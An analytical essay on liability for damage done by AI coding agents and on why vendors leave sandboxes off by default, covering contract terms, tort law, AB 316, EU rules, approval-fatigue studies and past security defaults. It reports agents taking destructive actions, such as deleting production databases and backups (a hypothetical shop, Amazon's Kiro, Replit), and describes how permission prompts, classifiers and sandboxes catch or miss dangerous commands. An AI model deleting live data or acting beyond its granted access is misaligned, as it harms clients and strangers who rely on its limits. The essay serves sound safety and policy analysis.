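Suppose a web agency with 20 developers looks after an online shop's website. One developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a test environment. The agent finds a key to the live system and deletes the shop's production database, the one that serves its customers, along with the backups stored beside it. The shop spends $100,000 reconstructing its records and loses $400,000 in sales. (These figures are illustrative.)

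The shop would first seek compensation from the agency, because the two have a contract. The agency can't easily blame the agent, since it chose the tool and held the key. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes two ways a business like this could be at fault under US law: negligent selection, which means delegating work without checking that the agent is suitable, and negligent supervision. The agency also normally answers for what its employees do at work, so the developer is unlikely to pay, though a freelancer would have no employer to cover the loss.

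After paying the shop, the agency would look for somebody to share the bill:

- **The tool vendor** has a contract with the agency, but that contract caps what the vendor owes.
- **The model provider**, if it is a different company, usually has no contract with the agency at all.
- **The hosting service** received a valid request from a valid key and carried it out. Hosts are starting to address this situation in their contracts. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms*, for example, announced changes to clarify responsibility when an AI tool acts on a customer's account, including a tool from another company.

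If the agency pays $40 a month for each developer, twelve months of fees come to $9,600. Under a typical vendor contract, the agency could recover at most that amount, which is less than 2% of the shop's loss. In the earlier worked example, a vendor that bore so small a share of the loss would spend nothing on containment unless it had many more customers.

### What vendors promise their customers

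The table compares the standard terms for business customers, though large companies can sometimes negotiate better ones. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, recently renamed the product Grok Build.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor warrant that the product matches its documentation? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usual limit on what the vendor pays | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
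| Does the vendor exclude lost data? | Yes, among indirect losses | Not by name | Yes, even as a direct loss |
| Does gross negligence lift the cap? | No stated exception | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders' claims that the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive the product "as is", and the cap applies even to claims of negligence or strict product liability. The OpenAI column comes from the OpenAI Services Agreement of May 2025. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from a service that tracks companies' contracts, listed the same cap and the same kind of indemnity a year later. (An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's legal costs and damages.)

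The documentation warranty can give customers some recourse when containment fails. Suppose a vendor's manual states that sandboxed commands can't write outside the project folder, and a flaw allows one to do so. A Codex customer could claim that OpenAI had broken its warranty and recover something, up to the cap, but a Claude Code customer has no such warranty. However, the warranty makes every specific claim in the manual a legal risk for the vendor, so its lawyers may prefer vague manuals, which would make containment even harder for buyers to judge.

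Gross negligence, a much worse failing than ordinary carelessness, lifts both the liability cap and the exclusion of indirect losses in OpenAI's agreement. In Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* it lifts only the cap, so the exclusion of lost data still applies. California law governs most of Anthropic's contracts. The state's supreme court ruled in April 2025 that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury, but leaving a sandbox off by default is nowhere near that.

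Individual users can recover even less. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* limit its liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's limit for individuals is the greater of $100 and what they paid in the previous 12 months. Under that limit, the Codex customer who estimated that a destroyed server cost more than $10,000 could recover at most $2,400 if they paid $200 a month.

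### Duties that fall on the user

Cursor has the bluntest clause about agents. A customer who turns on automatic execution is "assuming all risks", including data loss and security vulnerabilities, and is solely responsible for "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring". The business agreement also makes customers responsible for their own backups. Schneider (2025) records in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Cursor added wording in June 2025 making users bear the risks of using its suggestions.

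OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for the actions of "dots and related agentic features". Users must also set appropriate limits and provide enough oversight for the task. ConductAtlas dates these duties to September 30, 2026, and describes dots as autonomous agents. OpenAI's wording seems broad enough to include Codex, although the separate Codex clause mentions only software licenses.

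Anthropic leaves business customers to decide where human review is appropriate. Under Anthropic's terms for individuals, Claude Code users on the Free, Pro and Max plans accept responsibility for all activity on their accounts.

GitHub allows "machine accounts" that only perform automated tasks, and holds the account's owner responsible for what the machine does. It provides its service as is and disclaims liability for losses from using it. Since March 2026, companies that buy Copilot directly have been under new AI terms, according to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, though older customers may still be under the previous ones. In the older terms, which ConductAtlas quotes, the customer retains "all responsibility for Your Code", including any Copilot suggestions they use.

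Under these clauses, users are supposed to supply safeguards that only the vendor can build well. For example, a user who turns on Claude Code's sandbox still depends on the vendor to fix any flaws in it.

### Copyright claims get better treatment

Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere all promise, with exceptions, to defend business customers accused of shipping code that infringes a copyright, and they exempt this promise from their liability caps. None of them makes a similar promise for a client's database that an agent deletes. A software agency could therefore get far more help if its agent copies twenty lines of somebody else's code than if the agent destroys a client's business.

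GitHub has extended its indemnity even to unfinished products. Its *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) announced cover, without the usual cap, for enterprise customers who use preview features, but not for individual users.

Customers also indemnify vendors. Anthropic's business customers must cover outsiders' claims against Anthropic that relate to data the customer provided, and the cap doesn't apply to this duty either. If the shop sued Anthropic over its deleted records, Anthropic could try to pass the claim to the agency. The contract excludes claims that arise from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law, but the agency would have to show that a breach or violation occurred.

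Vendors have a reasonable argument for treating copyright claims differently from damage done by agents. The model provider chooses the training data, and customers can't inspect it. But the damage from a deleted database depends heavily on the customer's own keys and backups, which the vendor never sees. A vendor that covered all such damage would be insuring a hospital and a hobby project for similar fees, despite their different risks.

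But vendors already use conditions to control this kind of risk. Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings*, in a 2024 version, withdrew protection against copyright claims from Copilot customers who hadn't set a filter for duplicated code to "Block". OpenAI and Anysphere withdraw cover for outputs if the customer has disabled relevant safety features. A vendor could offer to pay for an agent's damage, up to a fixed sum, as long as the sandbox was on. Customers would have a reason to leave it on, and the offer would cost a vendor less if its sandbox worked. None of these standard contracts contains such an offer.

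### Obstacles in American courts

The shop never agreed to the vendor's cap, so the cap doesn't bind it. The shop would have to sue in tort, the area of law that covers harm between people who may have no contract. In a negligence claim, the shop must show that the vendor owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss.

OpenAI's Codex has its sandbox on by default, which would be useful evidence against a vendor that leaves its sandbox off. Gabison and Xian note that courts may consider alternative designs when someone claims a product's design is defective. Anthropic could reply that auto mode is a reasonable alternative.

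The shop could also argue that the tool is a defective product. Product liability is often strict, meaning that the manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. But software has features of both products and services, and Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they gain autonomy. Courts usually hold service providers liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida did allow product liability claims against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, but that case concerned a teenager's death.

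The shop has lost only data and money, which makes the economic loss rule relevant. In most states, people generally can't use negligence or product liability to recover a purely financial loss from a stranger. Without such a rule, one mistake could lead to claims from a long chain of businesses. In 2019, the California Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak nearby, outside Los Angeles, led residents to move away. The businesses couldn't recover the lost income because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property.

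The shop could argue that deleting its database damaged its property. American courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. A federal court in Arizona ruled in 2000 that lost programming counted as physical damage, while a federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that data wasn't tangible property.

California also makes an exception for some special relationships. In 1979 its supreme court let a restaurant sue a contractor for business lost to delays in renovating the building, even though the restaurant's landlord had hired the contractor. The contractor knew whose restaurant it was working on, whereas a vendor of coding agents has probably never heard of the shop.

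Causation is also hard to prove. The vendor could blame the developer's vague request, the key's broad permissions or the host's decision to delete backups immediately. Rerunning the agent isn't enough to settle the question, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt. A claim about missing containment should be easier to prove than one about the model's judgment, because an expert can test whether a particular sandbox would have blocked the command. The sandbox wouldn't have helped, though, if the developer had already given the agent access to the affected server.

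The agency has a contract, so it faces the cap instead. Delta Air Lines is suing to recover more than a similar cap would allow. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta estimated its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited what it owed. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Delta can afford a long case over losses that large, but the agency would probably spend $9,600 on lawyers before the first hearing.

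No well-known court ruling has decided who pays when a coding agent does damage. Anthropic and OpenAI send disputes with business customers to private arbitration, so a customer could win without anyone else finding out.

### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

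In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

AB 316 stops both the agency and the vendor from blaming the agent, but they can still blame each other and raise other defenses. A vendor can still argue that it didn't cause the loss, couldn't have foreseen it or should share the blame with somebody else. The law doesn't create a duty toward the shop or abolish the economic loss rule.

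### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further, though mostly for consumers. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive removes several of the obstacles above. A vendor can't exclude or limit this liability by contract. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. The vendor remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce, and the maker of a defective component, which might include a model provider, can also be liable.

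But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses:

- death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work.

If Claude Code deleted a hobbyist's family photographs, the hobbyist could use the directive to claim the cost of recovering them. A freelancer who lost a client's code couldn't claim because the code is work data, and neither could the shop in our example, because it is a company. If the addresses of the shop's customers leaked, they couldn't claim for the loss of privacy itself. The directive therefore doesn't cover most of the serious damage that a coding agent can do.

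Each member state must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. If a country misses the deadline, people there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and would have to use the older national rules. Businesses might have gained more from a separate proposal to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### Amazon blames the user

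In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon publicly disputed this account. It attributed the outage to an employee's misconfigured access permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or without one. It also said that the interruption affected a single cost-tracking service in one region, and that it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

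Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But people often give agents too much access by mistake, and one of the main purposes of containment is to limit the damage when they do. So the deletion could be "user error" and the tool could still be badly contained. Replit, by contrast, apologized after its agent deleted Lemkin's database.

Amazon was the vendor, the user and the host, so it bore the direct costs no matter who was at fault. It still had a commercial reason to blame an employee, because it sells Kiro to other companies.

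### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply

Economists who study law would instead ask who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the loss, it has a reason to prevent such losses whenever prevention is worthwhile.

Users can limit damage in ways vendors can't. They know what their data is worth, decide which keys the agent can reach, and can keep backups where the agent can't delete them. Users also choose how much risk to take, and some bypass permission checks altogether. If vendors had to pay for the resulting damage, careful customers would subsidize reckless ones through higher prices.

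Vendors can build one boundary that protects everybody, and they see far more accidents than any single customer does. Gabison and Xian argue that users may struggle to spot a defect and be unable to fix one they find. They also acknowledge that a vendor can't predict how people will use its agent, and so can't easily estimate what it might owe.

It is often cheapest for both the vendor and the customer to take precautions. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance per year that an agent deletes its live data, which costs $50,000 without a backup and $5,000 with one. A backup costs the customer $50 a year. A better boundary around the agent costs the vendor $10 per customer and cuts the chance of deletion to 0.2%. In the first year, precautions and expected losses total $500 per customer with neither measure, $100 with only the backup, $110 with only the boundary, and $70 with both.

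| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Backup only | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Boundary only | $10 | $100 | $110 |
| Both | $60 | $10 | $70 |

If customers bear the whole loss, they buy backups, but the vendor builds the boundary only if customers will pay extra for it. The total is $100 unless customers can tell that the boundary works. If the vendor bears the whole loss, it builds the boundary, but customers have no financial reason to keep backups, and the total is $110.

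A better rule makes the vendor pay only the $5,000 of losses that a backup wouldn't have prevented. The vendor then spends $10 on the boundary to avoid $40 of expected claims, and customers spend $50 on a backup to avoid $90 of expected loss that nobody would reimburse. The total cost, including the remaining expected loss, falls to $70.

Herbosch (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Liability for AI Agents*, without the numbers. People who choose to use an AI agent have good reason to be careful if they bear their own losses. If they also understood the risks, they would choose safer products, and developers would need little further incentive from the law. But even the developer can't fully predict what an agent will do, so users can't be fully informed. Herbosch therefore favors strict liability for developers, reduced when the user was careless.

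Outsiders such as a patient or a cyclist are even less able to protect themselves, because they may not know that anyone is using AI. Herbosch argues that they should be able to claim against both the developer and the user. The developer's liability would again be strict, while the user's would depend on how much the user could reasonably have known. In our example, the shop could then sue both the vendor and the agency.

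Herbosch would expect more care from users as developers give them better information. This would reward vendors for being honest about weaknesses. Anthropic, for instance, discloses in its manual that Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover everything, which would strengthen the case for expecting customers to take precautions. But a vendor shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by mentioning a dangerous default deep in a manual. Courts would have to consider what users were likely to understand as well as what the vendor published.

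Herbosch also warns against making developers pay for all the harm if they can't collect all the benefits. A tool that helps volunteers maintain free software might benefit millions of people who pay the vendor nothing. Full liability could discourage vendors from offering such a tool, so Herbosch suggests spreading some of the cost through insurance or public subsidies.

Legal claims are expensive too. In the numerical example, sharing the loss saves $30 per customer compared with making customers bear all of it. With a 0.2% chance of an accident, that gain disappears if the average claim costs $15,000 to resolve. A dispute over one deleted database could easily cost more. Liability would work best for large losses, or for small ones if there were a cheap way to settle them, such as a fixed payment.

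### How much liability explains

Vendors' contracts with their customers don't necessarily cause underinvestment. In Tsoy's model, moving a loss from the customer to the provider changed only the price. Liability caps do more harm when customers can't judge the risk and so don't demand a lower price for bearing it. For outsiders, the problem is tort law, which gives a business like the shop little chance of recovering anything from the vendor.

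Weak liability doesn't explain why some vendors turn their sandbox on by default and others don't. If it were the main reason for leaving sandboxes off, the vendors whose contracts protect them most should have the weakest defaults, and the terms in the table don't show this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same 12-month cap, but only OpenAI turns on its sandbox by default. Cursor excludes lost data more explicitly than either of them, yet its sandbox has also been on in its recommended mode. Weak liability could still lead all of these companies to spend too little on containment.

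## Friction, competition and what developers want

Perhaps developers don't want containment. If so, a vendor that leaves its sandbox off is giving customers what they ask for, and a rival that required one would lose customers. That wouldn't be a market failure, as long as developers understood the risk and bore the losses themselves. But this explanation holds only if developers have considered sandboxes and rejected them, and if sandboxes do get in their way.

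### A survey of agent users

Before building SideKernel, a sandbox for Macs, Prasakis surveyed 80 people from a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech. Of these, 68 used coding agents. Among the 68, 26 people (38.2%) currently ran their agents in some kind of isolated environment, 7 (10.3%) had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) never had. The 35 could give several reasons:

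- 60% had never considered it;
- 31.4% didn't know of any good options;
- 25.7% didn't think the security was worth the effort;
- 20% thought their agent's built-in sandbox was enough;
- 11.4% had looked into it and found it too difficult.

At most 13 of the 35 had considered a sandbox and decided it was too much trouble. The larger group had never thought about it, so a vendor that leaves the sandbox off isn't responding to a request from them.

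People who had tried isolation were less happy with it. Six of the seven who had given it up said the security wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, eight complained of having to set up their tools and logins from scratch, eight of trouble with networking, and seven of difficulty sharing files with the rest of the machine. Only four found it slow. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Some said they would like a sandbox that was "nearly invisible".

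The survey was small and informal, and Prasakis wrote the answer options while planning a product to solve such problems. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis thinks real adoption is probably well below 38.2%. But the survey may also have missed some sandboxes. Seven people who had "never used" isolation said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If all seven had one running, the share would rise to 49%. Since 87% of the agent users used Claude Code, some of the seven may instead have been relying on a sandbox that was off.

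### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving one routine request after another. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code. According to Anthropic, by August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Developers evidently use their judgment when a question seems worth their attention.

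*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) estimates how often approval prompts would interrupt real work, using logs of 52 coding sessions with 28,087 agent actions. Even if the user had already approved routine commands and edits, 28.5% of the actions would have triggered a prompt, or about 154 per session. Assuming five seconds per prompt, Zhao puts the interruptions at about 13 minutes per session. However, Zhao is promoting a rival system designed to remove prompts, and the sessions were long, averaging 540 actions.

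Waiting can waste far more than those 13 minutes. Anthropic admits that prompts stop users from starting a large task and walking away. If the agent asks a question just after its user leaves for lunch, it does nothing for an hour. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose work across several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for access to folders. The complaint is plausible, though Anthropic chose which customers to feature.

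### Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands

Users could approve 97% of commands without being careless, because nearly all the commands may be harmless. Anthropic therefore tested what people do when a command is dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

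The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's permission classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Asking both the classifier and the person would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

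People also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, stopping about 17% early in the session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of those commands at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

The testers had little reason to care, since they weren't working on their own projects. A developer guarding an employer's database might do better than 13.6%. But real dangerous commands often look like part of the job, which makes them harder to spot than the ones in the study. The experiment also didn't measure how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, although Anthropic's other tests suggest this one rarely blocks harmless work.

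Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

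Anthropic published this while announcing that auto mode would become the default, and it had an obvious interest in the result. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that better conditions would be unlikely to reverse it. But the experiment had no sandbox group, so it supports replacing prompts without showing that a classifier is the best replacement.

### When ignoring a warning is sensible

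The testers who clicked through may not have been foolish. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people often have good reason to ignore security advice. Following it costs everybody some effort every day, while the benefit goes only to the few who would otherwise have become victims. If an attack costs each victim H, advice that lowers the yearly chance of an attack by Δp is worth following only when

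yearly cost of following the advice < Δp · H

In one of Herley's examples, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Even perfect protection would save the average user only six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Users respond to that average saving, though security experts tend to talk about the ten hours each victim loses. Herley calculates that if people spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, the checking would take 164 times as much time as they lose to phishing.

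Approval prompts require a lot of effort by this standard. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to read, a developer has to read for about 14 hours to reach one dangerous command. If the developer catches only 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, stopping one takes about 82 hours of reading. That isn't worthwhile if the usual accident loses an afternoon's work, but it could be if the agent can reach a customer database.

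Herley complains that nobody has good data on how often attacks succeed, but doesn't claim that security advice is useless. Nobody has good data for coding agents either, so a developer who clicks through a prompt is guessing about the risk.

Many of the users Herley described also had less reason to worry about security because their banks refunded stolen money. A developer may likewise bear only part of the loss when an agent leaks a client's data. But unlike a bank, which can improve its own security to reduce the fraud it pays for, the client can't improve the agent. Clicking "approve" can therefore be rational for the developer even when it leaves everyone worse off overall.

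Herley's argument is much stronger against prompts than against sandboxes, because developers have to respond to every prompt but have to think about a sandbox only during setup and when something breaks.

### Shipping first and securing later

Anderson explains why a vendor might neglect security even when customers would benefit from it. Many information products become more valuable to each user as more people adopt them. They also cost a lot to develop but little to copy, and customers find it expensive to switch. These conditions favor whichever firm gets ahead, so vendors have a strong incentive to release early. Anderson calls the so-called Microsoft philosophy of "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets.

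A growing platform also needs people to write software for it. Anderson argues that mandatory security would have made Windows less attractive to application developers, who could easily bypass its access controls. Add-ons for coding agents raise a similar problem. Anthropic at first ran local MCP servers inside Cowork's virtual machine, then moved them out because updates to the virtual machine kept breaking them and some needed to work with programs on the user's computer, such as databases.

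The order of the tools' launches fits Anderson's argument. Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot were running commands before Codex and Gemini CLI existed, and only the last two had a sandbox at launch. Five products aren't much evidence, though, and OpenAI was presumably in as much of a hurry as its rivals.

Customers also seem less locked in than Windows users were. The 68 agent users in Prasakis' survey named about two agents each, at least 133 in total. Someone with two agents installed can easily stop using the more annoying one. That makes being first less valuable, but it gives vendors another reason to avoid friction.

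Like the case for waiting, Anderson's argument explains a late sandbox better than one that is still off a year after its release.

### Charging by the token

A vendor that charges by the token earns nothing while an agent waits for permission. Suppose an agent uses $6 of tokens per hour of work but spends 20 minutes of each hour waiting. Removing the waits raises the vendor's revenue from $4 to $6 an hour. This gives the vendor a reason to remove permission prompts, but it can do that by sandboxing the agent. Usage pricing discourages containment only when containment prevents work, and even then the agent may use extra tokens trying to get around the restriction.

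Anthropic's choices in August 2026 don't look like an attempt to sell more tokens. The company made auto mode the default first for subscribers, whose longer sessions don't automatically bring in more money, while pay-as-you-go API customers still had to opt in. It also stopped charging subscribers for the tokens that the classifier uses.

Longer sessions can still help Anthropic's business, since subscribers who reach their usage limits may buy a bigger plan. The company reports that within Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The keenest programmers may have adopted it first, which would explain some of the difference. But any vendor would like to advertise that kind of increase, whether it charges by the token or by the month, so usage pricing is probably only a small extra reason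 to favor autonomy.

### Why the 84% figure didn't settle the matter

Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Because the operating system limits what a command can damage, the tool can run it without asking, and the user has to approve only actions that would go beyond those limits. *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a blog post by the consultancy Develeap, attributes the figure to Anthropic's internal testing, so other users may see a different reduction.

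The size of the effect is plausible. In Zhao's session logs, a basic sandbox combined with a separate copy of the project would have cut the share of actions that needed approval from 28.5% to 5%, a fall of 83%. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* also cites fewer interruptions as a reason for building a sandbox. If containment saves developers so much time, it is strange that vendors were slow to offer it and that some still leave it off.

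Part of the answer is that many developers had already found a faster way than sandboxing to avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A sandbox saves no time for someone who already bypasses every prompt. It only adds security, and it can break things that worked before.

The 84% figure also doesn't count the time that users spend fixing things. At Zhao's rate of 154 prompts per session and five seconds each, removing 84% of them saves about 11 minutes. If the sandbox causes one problem that takes an hour to diagnose, it wipes out the savings from five or six sessions. Anthropic lists quite a few such problems in the manual for Claude Code's sandbox:

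| Task | Problem in the sandbox | Suggested fix | Does the fix keep the boundary intact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Docker containers | Docker is incompatible | Run the Docker commands outside | No |
| Testing JavaScript with Jest | Tests may hang or fail | Turn off a file-watching program | Yes |
| Sending code over SSH on a Mac | The connection fails | Switch to HTTPS, or run git's network commands outside | Only with HTTPS |
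| Using a database | Most database drivers can't connect | Run the script outside | No |
| Using GitHub's or Google Cloud's command-line tools on a Mac | Security certificate checks may fail | Usually, run the tool outside | No |
| Reaching a test server on the same machine | The sandbox blocks the direct connection | Open local connections on a Mac; run the command outside on Linux | No |

These are ordinary parts of a programmer's day, and many of the fixes give a command the user's full access again. A developer who needs several of these fixes does a lot of work for an incomplete sandbox. Still, only two of the 33 current and former users in Prasakis' survey complained that their usual tools didn't work inside a sandbox. Many of the respondents used virtual machines or add-on products, which may break different things.

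### Three operating systems and a cheaper substitute

Supporting several operating systems makes a default sandbox harder to ship. Claude Code's sandbox needs no extra software on a Mac, but on Linux it needs two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a change to their security settings. Cursor's sandbox works immediately on macOS but needs WSL2 on Windows and a recent kernel on Linux, according to its manual page *Terminal*. In Prasakis' survey, 60% of agent users worked on Macs, 54% on Linux and 32% on Windows, with some using more than one, so a vendor can't ignore any of them.

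But a vendor doesn't have to treat every platform the same way. Zed, another code editor, sandboxes its agent's terminal by default. On Macs, the sandbox uses the same built-in mechanism as Claude Code, and on Windows it relies on WSL and doesn't support other shells. Anthropic could have turned its existing sandbox on for Mac users alone. Its reason for not doing so can't have been the engineering work, but it might have been the effort of answering thousands of complaints about Docker.

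A permission classifier avoids many of these problems. It doesn't need a different boundary for each operating system, and Docker works normally because the commands it allows run unconfined. It also removes most prompts, which takes away the sandbox's main selling point. When the alternative was repeatedly clicking "approve", a developer might have turned on the sandbox for convenience and gained security as a side effect. Now the classifier provides that convenience without a sandbox, so the vendor has to sell the sandbox on security, which buyers struggle to judge.

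In a footnote to its account of its containment work, Anthropic describes the classifier as a layer of defense inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one".

### How much of the lag needs no market failure

Friction and engineering costs can plausibly explain most of the early delay and some of the reluctance to turn sandboxes on, but little of the weakness in sandboxes that users have enabled themselves.

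In early 2025, vendors were rushing out a new kind of product, and approval prompts were the quickest safeguard to build. Codex launched with a Mac sandbox, so building one in time was possible, but a company that put its engineers on something else first wasn't necessarily being reckless.

Whether sandboxes should be on by default is harder to judge. They can break tools, which is a good reason to hesitate, and the classifier is better than prompts that nobody reads. But Codex, Cursor and Zed all turned their sandboxes on by default, so developers can't find them intolerable. Claude Code was more than twice as common as Codex in Prasakis' survey, which might be because developers prefer its looser default, but they might equally prefer its model or its price. Vendors seem able to compete with either default.

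Developers who turn on Claude Code's sandbox have already accepted its friction. Some of their tools need cloud credentials, but they are unlikely to want every command to have access to those credentials, or commands to run unprotected when the sandbox fails to start. Dislike of friction is therefore a poor explanation for allowing either. It also can't justify losses to strangers, who get none of the time saved.

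Even where friction explains a vendor's decision, developers' preferences are a good guide only if developers have formed them. Of the 35 people surveyed who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered one, and the survey can't show what they would have done if a sandbox had already been running.

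## Changing the default setting

Other software gives some idea of what those people might have done. In 2011, Google introduced optional two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Seven years later, fewer than one in ten active accounts used it. Google then started turning it on automatically, and by February 2022 it had added more than 150 million accounts.

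### Why an option isn't enough

Many people never look for an option. Others know about it but put off turning it on, especially if they have to do it repeatedly, as Claude Code users do with the sandbox in each new project. Swanson (2025) argues in *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default* that developers are already stretched and that many will go without security if they have to dig through guides to get it.

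People also treat a default as advice. A developer who finds the sandbox off by default may reasonably assume that the vendor, which knows the tool best, thinks most users don't need sandboxing.

Turning the sandbox on by default also saves work overall. Suppose a tool has a million users, and each would need half an hour to learn about the sandbox, turn it on and fix whatever breaks. That is 500,000 hours. If twenty engineers spent a year on the problem, or about 36,000 hours, and cut each user's share to five minutes, the total would be about 120,000 hours. Without a default, most users wouldn't spend the half hour and would go unprotected.

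The same arithmetic applies to a bad default, which wastes everybody's time at once.

### Windows XP's firewall

When Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001, the built-in firewall was off by default. The Blaster worm in August 2003 and the Sasser worm in spring 2004 infected Windows machines whose owners had only connected them to the internet. In August 2004, Microsoft turned the firewall on by default in Service Pack 2, a free update.

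The firewall blocked unrequested incoming connections but allowed outgoing ones, so most home users had little reason to notice it. Some programs stopped working. Microsoft published a list of about fifty that might have problems, and Windows let users unblock programs individually.

Microsoft later reported that its malware removal tool was cleaning a smaller share of Service Pack 2 machines than of machines running older versions of XP. The difference can't all be credited to the firewall, because the same update added memory protections, handled attachments more carefully and pushed people toward automatic updates. People who installed it may also have looked after their computers better.

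Attackers increasingly used browsers, email attachments and documents, and a firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop those attacks. Worms could also still get in through the firewall's exceptions. Conficker infected millions of machines from late 2008 and spread especially well inside organizations, where the firewall had an exception for file sharing.

### Internet macros in Office

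A macro is a small program inside a document, and criminals had been emailing malicious ones since the 1990s. In 2022, Microsoft changed Office to block macros from the internet by default. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* gives malware and ransomware as the reasons.

Office already blocked macros until the user allowed them. According to Check Point Research's *The death of please enable macros and what it means*, a user who opened a document containing macros saw a warning with a button, and one click ran them. Criminals wrote documents that told people to click the button. For files from the internet, Microsoft replaced the button with a link to an article about the danger. Companies could have blocked these macros earlier, but Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* notes that the administrator setting to do so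 was off by default.

The rollout began in April 2022. Microsoft suspended it that summer and resumed it in July, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macros in email campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using container files (such as compressed archives) and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. At least ten groups that Proofpoint tracked had started using shortcuts since February 2022.

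These percentages don't show whether there were fewer attacks overall. For every 100 macro campaigns at the start, 66 disappeared. If there were also 20 campaigns of the newer kind, they increased by 35, so the total fell. The total rose if there were more than about 38 of the newer kind to begin with.

The timing also makes the figures harder to interpret. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable an older type of macro, but most of the period Proofpoint studied came before the main block reached users. Proofpoint thinks attackers were responding to the announcements, which is plausible because criminals have to plan ahead. But a single group can also change the figures. Use of the older macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was busy that month.

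So the change made one popular attack much less attractive, and criminals had to put effort into developing others. Proofpoint's data can't show how many victims the change spared.

### Google's automatic enrollment

Google encouraged people to enroll in two-step verification for years before it began enrolling them automatically, according to Fortune (2021). It made the change mainly because attackers kept stealing passwords. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reports that Google also required two-step verification for more than two million YouTube creators, and that account compromises fell by 50% among the users it had enrolled automatically.

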